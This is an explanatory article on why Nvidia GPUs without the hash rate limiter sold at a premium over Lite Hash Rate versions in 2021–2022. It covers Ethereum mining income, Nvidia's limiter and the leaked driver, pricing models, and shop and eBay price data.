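# Price premiums for unrestricted Nvidia GPUs over Lite Hash Rate models, 2021–2022

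## Ethereum mining and Nvidia's hash rate limiter, February to May 2021

In May 2021, Nvidia introduced the Lite Hash Rate (LHR) label for GeForce gaming cards with a built-in limit on mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A card's graphics processing unit (GPU) can be used for mining as well as for drawing video game images, and in 2020 and 2021 mining paid so well that miners and gamers competed for the same cards. The limiter cut a card's Ethereum mining speed by about half without changing its gaming speed. Three popular models, the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, had already been on sale without the limiter, so for some months buyers could choose between two versions of the same card, and the unrestricted version cost more.

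### How a graphics card earned money

Ethereum is a public ledger of transactions with its own currency, ether. Until its developers changed the system in September 2022, it ran on proof of work, which *Ethereum Mining Is Going Away, and Miners Are Not Happy* (Kharif and Pan, 2022) describes as a contest. Miners used computers to work on hard mathematical problems in order to add blocks of transactions to the ledger, and they received cryptocurrency as a reward. The problems have no shortcut, so the computer tries one candidate answer after another. Each try is a hash, and a graphics card's hash rate is the number of hashes it computes per second, usually given in megahashes (millions of hashes) per second, or MH/s.

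CryptoSlate's *GPU mining could eventually be profitable* calculates the total daily income of all miners as the price of a coin times the coins paid per block times the blocks per day. Miners also earned transaction fees and a smaller reward for valid blocks that narrowly missed inclusion in the main chain, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF). On average, a card's share of this income equalled its share of the network's total hash rate, so a card earned less when other miners added cards.

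Bitcoin mining had long since moved to specialised machines, but Ethereum could still be mined profitably on ordinary graphics cards. According to K33's *ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge*, Ethereum miners earned $18 billion in 2021, slightly more than Bitcoin miners, and Ethereum accounted for around 95% of all GPU mining income. A limiter aimed at Ethereum alone therefore affected nearly all the income a miner could earn with a gaming card.

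Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), a running index of sale prices on the auction site, put the daily mining profit per card in late February 2021, after electricity, at $5.67 for an RTX 3060 Ti and $8.84 for an RTX 3080. At eBay prices, the cards would have paid for themselves in 213 and 232 days, respectively. At Nvidia's suggested retail prices (MSRPs) of $399 and $699, they would have done so in under three months, which largely explains why so few cards sold at those prices.

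Resale prices also followed mining speed more closely than gaming speed. The RTX 3070 is faster in games than the 3060 Ti and had an MSRP $100 higher, but both cards have the same memory and mine at about 60 MH/s after tuning. In February, the 3070 averaged $940 on eBay, only slightly more than the 3060 Ti. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Pricing for All GPUs Continues to Rise Due to Mining* cited this as a strong sign that miners were buying most of these cards. By the last full week of the month, the 3060 Ti cost more than the 3070.

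### The shortage and the scale of miners' buying

Miners contributed to the shortage, but so did pandemic demand for gaming computers, tight chip production, and the release of much faster cards by Nvidia and its rival AMD in late 2020. Miners also had advantages over gamers. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, who could sell a complete shipment at once, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). An RTX 3090 had recently been earning them about $15 a day. When desktop cards ran out, some miners in China hoarded gaming laptops instead, according to The Block's *Some Ethereum miners are turning to gaming laptops* (2021).

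The most widely repeated figure for Ethereum miners' total spending on graphics cards is $15 billion. It comes from Bitpro Consulting, a company that buys and refurbishes mining hardware, and Kharif and Pan reported it for Bloomberg in June 2022 without giving a method or period. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* and Cibean's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards* both date the spending to the preceding 18 months. The figure covers cards of every make but excludes processors, power supplies and other mining machine parts.

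Tom's Hardware used sales data from the market research firm Jon Peddie Research to estimate how many cards miners bought with the $15 billion. Desktop graphics cards sold for an average of $1,056 in 2021, so the money would have bought about 14.2 million of them. That would be 19% of the roughly 73.55 million desktop cards that manufacturers shipped between October 2020 and March 2022. Tom's Hardware arrived at "about 10%" by adding a roughly equal number of laptop chips to the total. Cibean, also citing Jon Peddie Research, gives an average price of almost $800 for 2021, which would raise the estimate to nearly 19 million cards.

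Other estimates fall in the same broad range. Bitpro's own chief executive, Mark D'Aria, assumed there were 10 million GPUs on the Ethereum network when he calculated what miners would earn elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* started from the network's final hash rate, equal to about 9.5 million RTX 3080s, and guessed that the number of cards was closer to 20 million because many were older and slower. Some of those cards predate the boom. The $15 billion figure is best treated as an industry insider's estimate, accurate to within roughly a factor of two.

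The figures are smaller for the months when Nvidia was designing its response. The company estimated its sales to miners in the last quarter of 2020 at $100 million to $300 million, Tom's Hardware reported. Miners and scalpers together bought roughly 25% of current-generation cards, or about 700,000, in the first quarter of 2021, according to TechPowerUp.

### The RTX 3060 and the driver that lifted its limit

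Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before it launched the RTX 3060. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote for the company that the card's driver software would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia offered miners a new line of Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP), which had no display outputs. The company said it wanted to get GeForce cards to gamers. It also had a commercial interest in selling miners separate cards, because these fetched higher prices and could not later be resold to gamers in competition with new GeForce cards, as used mining cards had been in 2018.

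Ethereum mining was easy to detect because its calculations consist almost entirely of random reads from memory, a pattern that games and most other programs do not share. To stop miners from replacing the driver, Nvidia had the card check for the company's digital signature on both the driver and the BIOS, the basic software stored on the card.

In March 2021 Nvidia mistakenly sent a signed driver that let RTX 3060 cards mine at full speed, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The first reports of this had appeared by 15 March, when TechPowerUp published *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021). Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. In *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Smith (2021) pointed out that the withdrawal came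 too late because the signature was genuine, the driver had no expiry date, and anyone with a copy could pass it on.

The release did not open the card to every miner. The driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Nvidia's other checks also still worked, including those for a narrow connection to the motherboard and a missing monitor. Both are common in mining farms, which often attach many cards to one computer. The release mainly benefited people with one or two cards in an ordinary PC, where an unlimited RTX 3060 could bring in around $5 a day.

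### Did the accidental release move prices?

eBay prices show little sign that the RTX 3060 became more expensive in mid-March. The recovered mining speed could earn about $75 a month (half of $5 a day). If buyers had valued it at that rate, the increase should have shown up in average prices within weeks.

For the period before the driver release, the available evidence shows price trends for the RTX 3060 but no published averages. In its launch week the card sold briskly despite the limiter, and its price drifted down along with those of most other Nvidia cards. Between 4 and 11 March its price was still falling, while those of the 3060 Ti, 3080 and 3090 rose. It turned upward in the week of 11–18 March, which includes the driver news, but so did the price of every other current Nvidia and AMD card. Tom's Hardware attributed the general rise to Bitcoin's record price on 13 March. The comparison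 is further complicated by a screenshot that circulated from 10 March and supposedly showed a Chinese modification defeating the limiter. Some buyers may have acted on it before The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) corrected the story two days later.

Average prices are available from late March onward:

| eBay sales, 2021 | RTX 3060 | RTX 3060 Ti | RTX 3070 | RTX 3080 |
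|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week in March (The Verge Today) | $828 | $1,226 | $1,239 | $2,160 |
| 20–30 March (Tom's Hardware) | $931 | $1,298 | $1,357 | $2,177 |
| 31 March–13 April (Tom's Hardware) | $922 | $1,320 | $1,381 | $2,246 |
| 13–27 April (Tom's Hardware) | $917 | $1,375 | $1,391 | $2,199 |

The rise from $828 to $931 was probably not an effect of the driver. The first figure comes from a separate survey whose compiler removed fake listings by hand, and the 3070, which the driver did not affect, shows a similar difference between the two surveys. In the Tom's Hardware series, the price of the RTX 3060 fell 1.5% in the month after the driver's release, while the 3060 Ti rose 6% and the 3070 rose 2.5%.

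An early, one-time price rise around 15 March remains possible, but the data could not separate it from the Bitcoin rally. The price level also does not show whether demand came from miners or gamers. At $931, the RTX 3060 cost about $19 per megahash if the buyer could mine at full speed, close to the 3060 Ti's $21, which suggests mining demand. However, it also cost about $11 per frame per second in games, close to the 3060 Ti's $12, so gaming demand could explain the same price.

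### The revised limiter and the LHR label

Nvidia fixed the limiter on the RTX 3060 first. On 29 April it released driver 466.27 and made it the minimum version for RTX 3060 cards shipping from mid-May, so that the leaked driver would not run on them. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, thought it likely that Nvidia had blown one-way fuses in the new chips to block the older BIOS, and therefore the older drivers. The packaging did not change, so buyers could not tell from it whether an RTX 3060 would accept the leaked driver.

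Nvidia took a larger step on 18 May 2021, when Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards would have a reduced Ethereum hash rate and start shipping in late May. This time, the companies that build and sell cards around Nvidia's chips would label them "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the box and in shop listings. Cards already sold kept their full hash rate.

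The labelling differed because the RTX 3060 had been limited since its first day on sale, whereas the other three cards had launched without a limit. Adding one without changing the label would have given buyers less than they had come to expect from the model name. Mott, in *Nvidia Is Halving the Ethereum Hash Rate*, saw the labelled versions as a likely way to avoid the class-action lawsuits that could follow if Nvidia slowed cards people already owned. The limited cards also had chips with new model numbers, which Alderson (2021), in *NVIDIA announces 'Lite Hash Rate' anti-mining refresh*, listed from the catalogue of the card maker Galax. The RTX 3080's chip, for example, was GA102-202.

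Nvidia did not apply the limiter to the RTX 3090. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle* that the card, with an MSRP of about $1,500, returned less per dollar than the RTX 3080 or 3060 Ti and attracted fewer miners. The RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti, which followed in June 2021, came only with the limiter.

### Same card, two mining speeds

The table shows which models allow a comparison. The hash rates come from Tom's Hardware's *GPU Prices Dropped Another 9% in the First Half of March* (March 2022).

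| Model | MSRP | Full hash rate (MH/s) | Limited hash rate, March 2022 (MH/s) | Full-rate version | Limited version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | 120 | – | September 2020 | None |
| RTX 3080 Ti | $1,199 | – | 77 | None | June 2021 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | 95 | 66 | September 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3070 Ti | $599 | – | 51 | None | June 2021 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | 61 | 43 | October 2020 | Late May 2021 |
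| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | 61 | 42 | December 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3060 | $329 | 49 | 34 | None by design; early cards could use the leaked driver | February 2021, revised mid-May |

The limited rates in the table are about 70% of the full rates because mining software had restored part of the lost speed by March 2022. In May 2021, the limiter cut the hash rate by close to the advertised half. Notebookcheck's *Initial tests prove the efficiency of the LHR mining limiter* reports that the Chinese site Expreview measured 20–22 MH/s on a revised Zotac RTX 3060, compared with 40 MH/s on the first version. At half speed, as in May 2021, an LHR RTX 3080 should have mined at roughly 48 MH/s, and an LHR 3070 or 3060 Ti at roughly 31 MH/s.

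Expreview also ran games on the revised RTX 3060 and found the same performance as on the original. The evidence is less direct for the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, the three models that matter most here. Nvidia told Smith that the new versions of these cards matched the old ones in games and general computing. Smith had not seen the limiter interfere with any other task on the RTX 3060 and expected no interference on the faster cards. Tom's Hardware likewise listed one average frame rate per model, without separating the two versions.

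These three models therefore come close to a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control separate two otherwise similar groups. The two versions of the RTX 3070, for example, had the same name and gaming performance, and buyers could tell them apart from the box. The older version gave miners about twice the hash rate, but a gamer with no interest in mining had no reason to pay more for it. The other models don't allow this comparison because the RTX 3060 had no factory-made full-rate version, and the 3090 and the two later Ti models each came in only one version.

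The match is not perfect. Full-rate cards were made before LHR cards and, as months passed, were increasingly likely to be second-hand and worn from mining. Supply also differed, because Nvidia kept making LHR cards after May 2021, while the stock of new full-rate cards could only shrink. Smith expected shops to sell out of them quickly.

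## How mining income should translate into a price gap

Only miners had a reason to pay more for a full-rate card, so the price gap should depend on whether miners or gamers were setting the price of each version. In *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, Wilson (2022) modelled how the type of buyer affects a card's price and tested the model on resale prices from the summer of 2021. Wilson did not discuss the hash rate limiter, but the model extends easily to two versions of one card.

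### Who sets the price

The model depends on the marginal buyer, whose willingness to pay sets the market price. When cards are scarce, the highest bidders get them, and the marginal buyer is the last bidder to get one. That buyer is a miner for some card models and, for others, a gamer or someone else who wants the card for something other than mining.

If the marginal buyer is a miner, competition between miners pushes the price up until it equals everything the card should earn:

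C = a × H × E × T

Here C is the price of the card, a is the ether earned per day for each MH/s, H is the hash rate, E is the price of ether and T is the number of days of mining. Wilson assumes that miners cannot predict changes in the price of ether and so treat today's price as their best estimate of future prices. A card that earns $11.75 a day and has 141 days of mining left would cost about $1,657.

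Dividing both sides by H gives the price per megahash, which should be the same for every model whose price miners set. These prices should also rise and fall in proportion to the price of ether.

If the marginal buyer is a gamer, the card costs whatever that gamer thinks it is worth, and the price of ether does not affect it. This value must exceed the card's mining income, because otherwise a miner would outbid the gamer. Gamers' cards therefore cost more per megahash than miners' cards. Wilson predicts that only the models with the lowest price per megahash will rise and fall in price with ether.

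### Extending the model to two versions

Let M be the mining value of a full-rate card (a × H × E × T) and B its value to the marginal gamer. The LHR version has the same gaming value but only a share s of the hash rate (about 0.5 in May 2021), so its mining value is s × M. Each version sells for its gaming value or its mining value, whichever is higher.

| Who sets the prices | When | Full-rate price | LHR price | Premium |
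|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miners set both | B is below s × M | M | s × M | (1 − s) × M |
| Miners set only the full-rate price | B is between s × M and M | M | B | M − B |
| Gamers set both | B is above M | B | B | 0 |

Gamers cannot set the full-rate price while miners set the LHR price, because the full-rate card always has the higher mining value.

If miners set both prices, the two versions should cost the same per megahash. The full-rate card should therefore cost twice as much as the LHR card if the limiter halves the hash rate, and 43% more if the LHR card can reach 70% of the full rate.

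When gamers set the LHR price, the premium is smaller, because they pay more for that card than its mining income would justify. The premium is also much more sensitive to the price of ether. Suppose a full-rate card is worth $1,600 to a miner and either version is worth $1,200 to a gamer, so the premium is $400. If mining income falls by 10%, the full-rate card drops to $1,440 and the premium to $240, a fall of 40%. If miners set both prices, the premium would fall by only 10%.

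B also varies. It is what the last gamer to get a card will pay, so it rises when cards are scarce and falls when supply improves.

### The most a miner should pay

In all three cases the premium is at most (1 − s) × M, the value of the additional mining. In practical terms:

Ceiling = extra MH/s × daily income per MH/s × expected days of mining − extra electricity

Wilson took hash rates and income from the mining website Minerstat on 2 September 2021. A full-rate RTX 3080 ran at 97.88 MH/s and earned $11.75 a day, or about $0.12 per MH/s. An LHR version at half speed would run 48.9 MH/s slower and earn $5.87 a day less. TweakTown expected Galax's LHR 3080 to run at 43 MH/s, which would raise the difference to $6.59 a day.

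The number of days is the least certain part of the calculation. Wilson does not estimate it, but dividing the 3080's average price that summer, $1,661, by its daily income gives 141 days. By December 2021 the Ethereum Foundation expected mining to end in the first or second quarter of 2022, roughly four to ten months after the date of the Minerstat figures. The table uses 180 days, a round number within that range, though mining continued for 378 days.

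| Hash rate available on the LHR card | $0.12 per MH/s (Wilson, September 2021) | $0.082 per MH/s (November 2021) | $0.047 per MH/s (10 January 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the full rate | $1,060 | $720 | $410 |
| 70% of the full rate | $630 | $430 | $250 |
| 100% of the full rate | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figures are upper limits for an RTX 3080 before electricity costs. The two later income rates come from Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Drops 22% in Value Over the Past Week* (2022).

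Wilson's $0.12 is probably too high for the whole period. According to The Cryptonomist, a cryptocurrency news site, daily income per MH/s fell from a peak of $0.28 in mid-May 2021 to as little as $0.05 in June and July, then recovered to almost $0.09 in November. In mid-to-late September, Tom's Hardware put the 3080's profit at just over $5 a day after electricity, less than half of Wilson's figure. Ether had fallen by about a quarter by then, which explains only part of the difference. The middle column fits autumn 2021 better.

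Unlocks restore some of the LHR card's mining speed, which lowers the maximum premium a miner could justify. A partial unlock that Mujtaba described in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Tested In Ethereum Mining* raised the card from 50% to about 70% of its full mining speed, removing two fifths of that premium. A complete unlock, which arrived about a year after the first LHR cards, removes all of it except whatever a miner would pay to avoid depending on the unlocking software.

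A fall in ether's price also lowers the ceiling, and by a larger percentage if the network is still growing. From its November peak to 10 January 2022, ether lost a little over a third of its price, while income per MH/s fell by 43%. The approaching Merge also shortens the time left to mine. With 90 days left instead of 180, every figure in the table halves. The justified premium over an LHR 3080 at 70% speed in January 2022 would then be only about $125.

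### Electricity, resale and other coins

Electricity made little difference in 2021. Tom's Hardware listed 215 watts for an LHR 3080 mining at 66 MH/s and 285 watts for an RTX 3090 at 115 MH/s. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the extra 70 watts would cost $0.17 a day, or about $30 over 180 days. Electricity mattered more in 2022, when a card's total income was much closer to its power bill.

Miners could also switch an LHR card to another coin. TechSpot (2021), a hardware review site, noted that Ethereum was not the most profitable coin for these cards. The income a miner lost to the hash rate limit is therefore the full-rate card's income from Ethereum minus the LHR card's income from its best alternative, which is less than the loss calculated from Ethereum hash rates alone.

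Once mining ends, both versions are worth the same to a gamer, so the resale price cancels out of the premium. An owner who sells earlier can recover part of the premium from the next miner, but adding that amount to the formula would count the buyer's mining days twice, because the formula already includes them.

Expected resale value lowers the percentage premium without changing the dollar gap. If miners expect to sell either version to a gamer for $500 later, they can pay nearly $500 more for either one today. The full-rate card then costs less than twice as much as a half-speed LHR card, so the premium can be well below 100% even when miners set both prices.

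### Allowing for volatile coin prices

Risk does not necessarily reduce what a miner should pay. *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing* (Yaish and Zohar, 2023) treats each specialised Bitcoin-mining machine as a bundle of options, because on any given day the owner can pay for electricity and receive coins, or switch the machine off and pay nothing.

Their example is a machine that can mine one coin tomorrow using $250 of electricity. The coin costs $400 today and is equally likely to double or halve in price by then. At today's price, the mining profit would be $150. But the owner would switch the machine off if the coin fell to $200, so the profit would be either $550 or nothing, an average of $275. Neither $150 nor $275 is the right price for the opportunity to mine the coin.

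An investor could get the same results without the machine. The investor borrows $183.33 interest-free, adds $183.33 of their own money and buys eleven-twelfths of a coin. If the coin's price doubles, the holding is worth $733.33, which leaves $550 after repaying the loan. If the price halves, the holding is worth only enough to repay the loan. Since $183.33 of the investor's own money buys the same outcomes, nobody should pay more than that for the machine.

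Under this method, mining hardware is worth more when coin prices are volatile, because switching off limits a miner's losses but not the gains. The effect was probably small for a graphics card in 2021, because electricity took only a small part of the income and a miner would rarely have had reason to switch off. Without the option to switch off, a future coin is worth roughly today's price, as Wilson assumed.

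The larger problem is that Wilson assumes a card keeps earning the same amount of ether. The Cryptonomist reported that Ethereum's total hash rate rose by 102% from its low after China's 2021 mining ban, while ether rose by 77%. The two changes would have reduced dollar income per MH/s by about 12%. From August 2021, a rule change called EIP-1559 also destroyed part of the transaction fees that miners had collected. TechPowerUp counted 136,619 ether destroyed, worth about $434 million at the time.

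Miners who expected such changes would give more weight to the first few months of income. In Yaish and Zohar's calculations for a Bitcoin machine, a one-month delay in delivery cut its value by about 30%. Multiplying today's income by 180 days therefore gives a generous upper estimate. Miners may still have paid more, since Yaish and Zohar also found that the machine had historically sold for more than its calculated value.

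### Wilson's test

To see whether prices followed the model, Wilson used prices from StockX, an online marketplace that sells only unused graphics cards and inspects them before delivery. The data cover four Founders Edition cards, which Nvidia sells under its own name, from 3 June to 1 September 2021. Wilson compared the daily percentage change in each card's price with the change in ether's price that day, and later extended the data to 4 December.

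| Model | Average price, June–August | Price per MH/s | Change per 1% rise in ether, to 1 September | Change per 1% rise in ether, to 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $1,661 | $16.97 | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $1,027 | $17.05 | 0.19% | 0.03% (not significant) |
| RTX 3070 | $1,103 | $17.85 | 0.05% (not significant) | 0.03% (not significant) |
| RTX 3090 | $2,308 | $19.05 | 0.08% (not significant) | 0.04% (not significant) |

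The pattern in the first three months matches the prediction. The two cards with the lowest price per megahash moved with ether, and the other two showed no significant link. The result for the 3090 also fits its later price. In January 2022 it still sold for about $2,800 on eBay, and Tom's Hardware calculated that a miner would need 560 days to earn that back. Ethereum planned to end mining well before then, so mining income alone could not explain the price.

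The statistical support is weak, however. Ether accounted for less than 8% of the daily variation in the 3080's price and about 3% in the 3060 Ti's. Wilson also did not test whether the cards differed. The published figures imply a margin of error (two standard errors) of about 0.15 percentage points for the 3080 and about 0.2 for the 3070. If the estimates are independent, the difference between 0.22% and 0.05% could easily be due to chance. A proper comparison would need the daily data, because the same events may have affected both cards.

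Card prices rose less than the simple model predicts, which is 1% for each 1% rise in the price of ether. Resale value, which need not move with ether, could explain part of the shortfall. Miners may also have ignored daily price swings or expected new competitors to absorb the gains.

Wilson suggests that the 3060 Ti lost its link to ether because the end of mining was approaching. That would also explain the lower figure for the 3080, but not why the link disappeared for one card and survived for the other. For the 3060 Ti's average to fall so far, there must have been no positive link during the 94 additional days. The original result, which only just reached significance, may have been partly due to chance.

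### Were LHR cards in the data?

Wilson's prices probably come from full-rate cards only. James reports in *There will be no anti-mining LHR versions of existing Nvidia Founders Edition* that when Nvidia announced the LHR versions, it said it had no plans for LHR Founders Editions of the 3080, 3070 or 3060 Ti. The 3090 never had an LHR version.

This makes the StockX series cleaner than the usual eBay averages. Tom's Hardware did not try to separate LHR from full-rate cards in its eBay data. In its survey of August prices, TechSpot (2021) attributed a 6% fall in the average 3060 Ti price to what looked like an influx of LHR cards. Such an influx can lower the average even if neither version becomes cheaper. Wilson's data avoid that problem but contain no LHR prices, so they cannot measure the premium.

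In Wilson's table, the 3060 Ti's income is low for its hash rate. LHR cards may have affected the figure, but an inconsistent entry on Minerstat seems at least as likely. The 3060 Ti has nearly the same hash rate as the 3070, 60.21 against 61.79 MH/s, but only three quarters of the income, $5.55 a day against $7.42. At the $0.12 per MH/s that the other three cards earn, $5.55 corresponds to about 46 MH/s, or 77% of the listed speed. A half-speed LHR card would have earned about $3.61, and one unlocked to 70% about $5.06. If LHR cards were the cause, Wilson's figure would have to reflect a mixture of LHR and full-rate cards, which should also have lowered the listed hash rate.

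The error, if it is one, affects which cards count as good purchases for a miner, but not the StockX prices or their measured link to ether. At the listed incomes, the 3060 Ti would take 185 days to pay for itself, longer than the 3080 (141 days), the 3070 (149) or the 3090 (159). It would then be the least attractive of the four, and the model would not predict that its price followed ether.

### Evidence from other cards and longer periods

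A study of an AMD card suggests that daily comparisons miss much of the effect. In *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, Torres-González (2025) used Amazon prices for the RX 6700 XT in the United States, Germany and Japan from April 2021 to April 2022. Nvidia's limiter did not apply to this card. The study used an error-correction model, which estimates a long-run relationship between two prices and then measures how quickly they return to it after moving apart.

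In the long run, a 1% rise in the price of ether went with a rise in the card's price of 0.31% in the United States, 0.33% in Germany and 0.60% in Japan. The same-day link was not significant in any of the three countries. Torres-González calculated that prices took 14 days to return to the long-run relationship in the United States, 7 in Germany and 10 in Japan. By the study's own estimates, though, only about two thirds of a deviation from that relationship would have been corrected by then.

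The long-run relationship is less certain than the study suggests. The method normally requires both price series to wander without returning to a fixed level or trend, but the study's tests indicate that the German and Japanese card prices did return to one. The American series meets this condition, but its test score of −3.2 passes only because the study used a more lenient threshold than the usual one, which is about −3.3 or stricter.

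Torres-González also cites Islam and colleagues (2021), who found that the price of ether accounted for about 80% of the variation in the price of an older AMD card, the RX 570. That is far more than Wilson's 8%, but Islam and colleagues compared price levels, while Wilson compared daily changes. Two prices that both trend upward can correlate closely even if neither affects the other. Comparing daily changes avoids this problem but misses slow adjustments.

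Prices also appear to have followed income only loosely in the weeks after the May 2021 peak. TechPowerUp reported a Reddit user's calculation that eBay buyers were paying $26 per MH/s on 16 May and $20 some weeks later, a fall of 23%. Income per MH/s fell by about 80% between mid-May and its summer low. A card would have paid for itself in about 93 days at the peak, but in 400 days at the lower price and the lowest income. If buyers had still expected to recover their money in 93 days, the price would have dropped below $5 per MH/s.

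Buyers may have regarded the peak mining income as temporary. If so, and if miners still set the prices of both unrestricted and LHR cards, the premium should have fallen about as slowly as card prices did. Alternatively, gamers may have replaced miners as the marginal buyers of LHR cards as prices fell, in which case the premium should have shrunk much faster.

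## Two prices for the same card, May to December 2021

For most of the summer of 2021, shops sold both versions because LHR cards arrived slowly and board partners kept delivering full-rate ones. In June, the price comparison site Geizhals, which covers Austria, Germany, Poland and the UK, listed about 100 LHR models, with only 19 in stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU Stock Up Overseas As Crypto-Limited RTX Cards Arrive*. More than a hundred full-rate models were available. Tokyo shops switched to LHR cards sooner. A representative of the Dospara store said that LHR models were the only new cards arriving.

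Some early LHR cards never reached ordinary shops. PC Games Hardware (2021) reported on 9 May that the first revised RTX 3060 cards in China went to internet cafés. The model reached Korean shops later that month. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Increasing Production of GeForce RTX 3060 Graphics Cards* describes a further batch for Chinese cafés, due to ship on 10 July.

### Why board partners kept making full-rate cards

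Production cost does not explain why full-rate cards were more expensive. In July, the Swiss retailer Digitec said its prices were higher because Nvidia had started charging more for LHR chips. Igor's Lab, a German hardware site, asked Nvidia and three unnamed board partners, who all denied this. Board partners buy the chip and memory together at a price tied to Nvidia's MSRP and keep a margin of about 10–15%. The LHR chips cost them no more than before, and some LHR cards left the factory at a lower price. Igor's Lab added that many of the cards still being delivered were full-rate, although the first larger batches of LHR cards had just reached Germany.

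If both versions cost about the same to make and miners would pay more for full-rate cards, board partners had good reason to keep making them. Several industry insiders said this was happening. *Nvidia's RTX 3060 Flood in August* (Tom and KarbinCry, 2021) reported on 24 July that most new arrivals at the retailers contacted were full-rate cards, and that the retailers expected the same in August. Nvidia apparently required board partners to switch to Lite Hash Rate cards but set no strict deadline. TweakTown's *NVIDIA isn't clear with AIBs on making GPUs gimped for crypto mining* quotes a board partner who planned to "drag this process out if they let us" and a retailer whose late-July deliveries of the RTX 3070 were mostly full-rate.

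These reports rest entirely on unnamed sources and count as only one piece of evidence, because TweakTown took its quotations from a video by the same Tom, who runs the hardware site Moore's Law Is Dead. TechSpot's observations support parts of the account. The insiders expected Nvidia to ship many 3060 Ti cards in August to compete with AMD's new RX 6600 XT, and TechSpot saw more LHR 3060 Tis arriving that month. It also found that many of the 3070s on sale were still full-rate. The insiders also claimed that Nvidia had leaked the RTX 3060 driver on purpose in March, but no such observations support that claim.

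Shops and distributors may also have held back full-rate cards. Wccftech (2021) reported in August, without giving a source, that they were keeping a large stock to sell at very high prices in the next cryptocurrency boom. This would have been risky, because each day a card spent in a warehouse left its eventual buyer one day less to mine. The seller would gain only if ether rose quickly enough to make up for the lost time. Ether rose by about 60% in the month before TechSpot's August update, but mining profitability rose by only 20–30%.

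### Shop prices in Germany and Austria

The German hardware site 3DCenter surveyed shops in Germany and Austria every few weeks and recorded the lowest and highest prices of cards available for delivery. The table combines its figures as reprinted in *AMD & NVIDIA Graphics Card Prices Returning To Normal* (Mujtaba, 2021) and two articles from July and August (Wccftech, 2021). For two dates, the lowest price of the 3060 Ti is calculated from 3DCenter's percentage markups over the list price.

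| 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | RTX 3070 | RTX 3080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | €419 | €519 | €719 |
| 30 May | from about €900 | €1,269–1,649 | €1,999–2,499 |
| 20 June | €1,180 (only price) | €989–1,399 | €1,579–1,999 |
| 18 July | from about €700 | €879–1,290 | €1,199–1,719 |
| 8 August | €628–849 | €789–1,290 | €1,199–1,848 |

KitGuru (2021) noted that the 3060 Ti was the only Nvidia card to become more expensive between late May and 20 June. Its lowest price then almost halved by 8 August, while those of the 3070 and 3080 fell by 20% and 24%. This would make sense if full-rate 3060 Tis had nearly sold out in June and LHR cards had then restored supply. 3DCenter did not separate the two versions, so the tables don't show whether this happened.

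Mujtaba wrote in June that shops still had plenty of full-rate cards and charged more for them, but gave no separate prices. In August, the most expensive 3060 Ti cost 35% more than the cheapest. If the cheapest was an LHR card, any full-rate card in stock carried a premium of at most 35%. The premium would probably have been lower, because better coolers and more expensive brands account for part of the range. These shops may also have had no full-rate 3060 Tis left. The ranges for the 3070 (64%) and 3080 (54%) are too wide to be of much use.

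Prices then rose again. In a 3DCenter table from after 29 August, reprinted in Wccftech's *AMD Radeon & NVIDIA GeForce Graphics Card Prices Reach 6-Month High*, the cheapest 3060 Ti cost about €720, 72% above its list price, and the cheapest 3080 cost about €1,330.

### The August 2021 eBay snapshot

The clearest evidence on the premium in 2021 comes from eBay sales. TechSpot averaged the prices of new cards sold there during one week of each month, usually the third. In its August update, it listed separate prices for the unrestricted and Lite Hash Rate versions of the 3060 Ti and 3080.

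| eBay, August 2021 | Average of all sales | LHR | Full-rate | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $952 | About $850 | At least $1,250 | About $400, or 47% |
| RTX 3080 | $1,643 | $1,400–1,500 | $1,800 or more | At least $300–400, or 20–29% |

TechSpot recorded these prices after the partial unlock had raised LHR cards from 50% to about 70% of the full mining rate. It found that the unrestricted 3060 Ti cost 47% more than the LHR version and mined 43% faster. There is no matching pair of prices from before the partial unlock, so the unlock's effect on the premium is unknown.

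The separate prices are rounder and less certain than the averages. TechSpot did not say how many sales they were based on, and it described $1,250 as the least a buyer would have to spend on a full-rate 3060 Ti. That figure could be closer to an asking price than to an average of completed sales.

The averages provide a partial check. If LHR 3060 Tis sold for $850 and full-rate ones for $1,250, an average of $952 means that about a quarter of the cards sold were full-rate, which agrees with TechSpot's observation that most 3060 Tis on the market were by then LHR cards. The same calculation for the 3080, using $1,450 and $1,800, gives a full-rate share of 55%, yet TechSpot described the 3080 as mostly LHR too. Full-rate 3080s would have been a minority only if they sold for more than about $1,840 on average, so their premium was probably larger than the lowest prices suggest.

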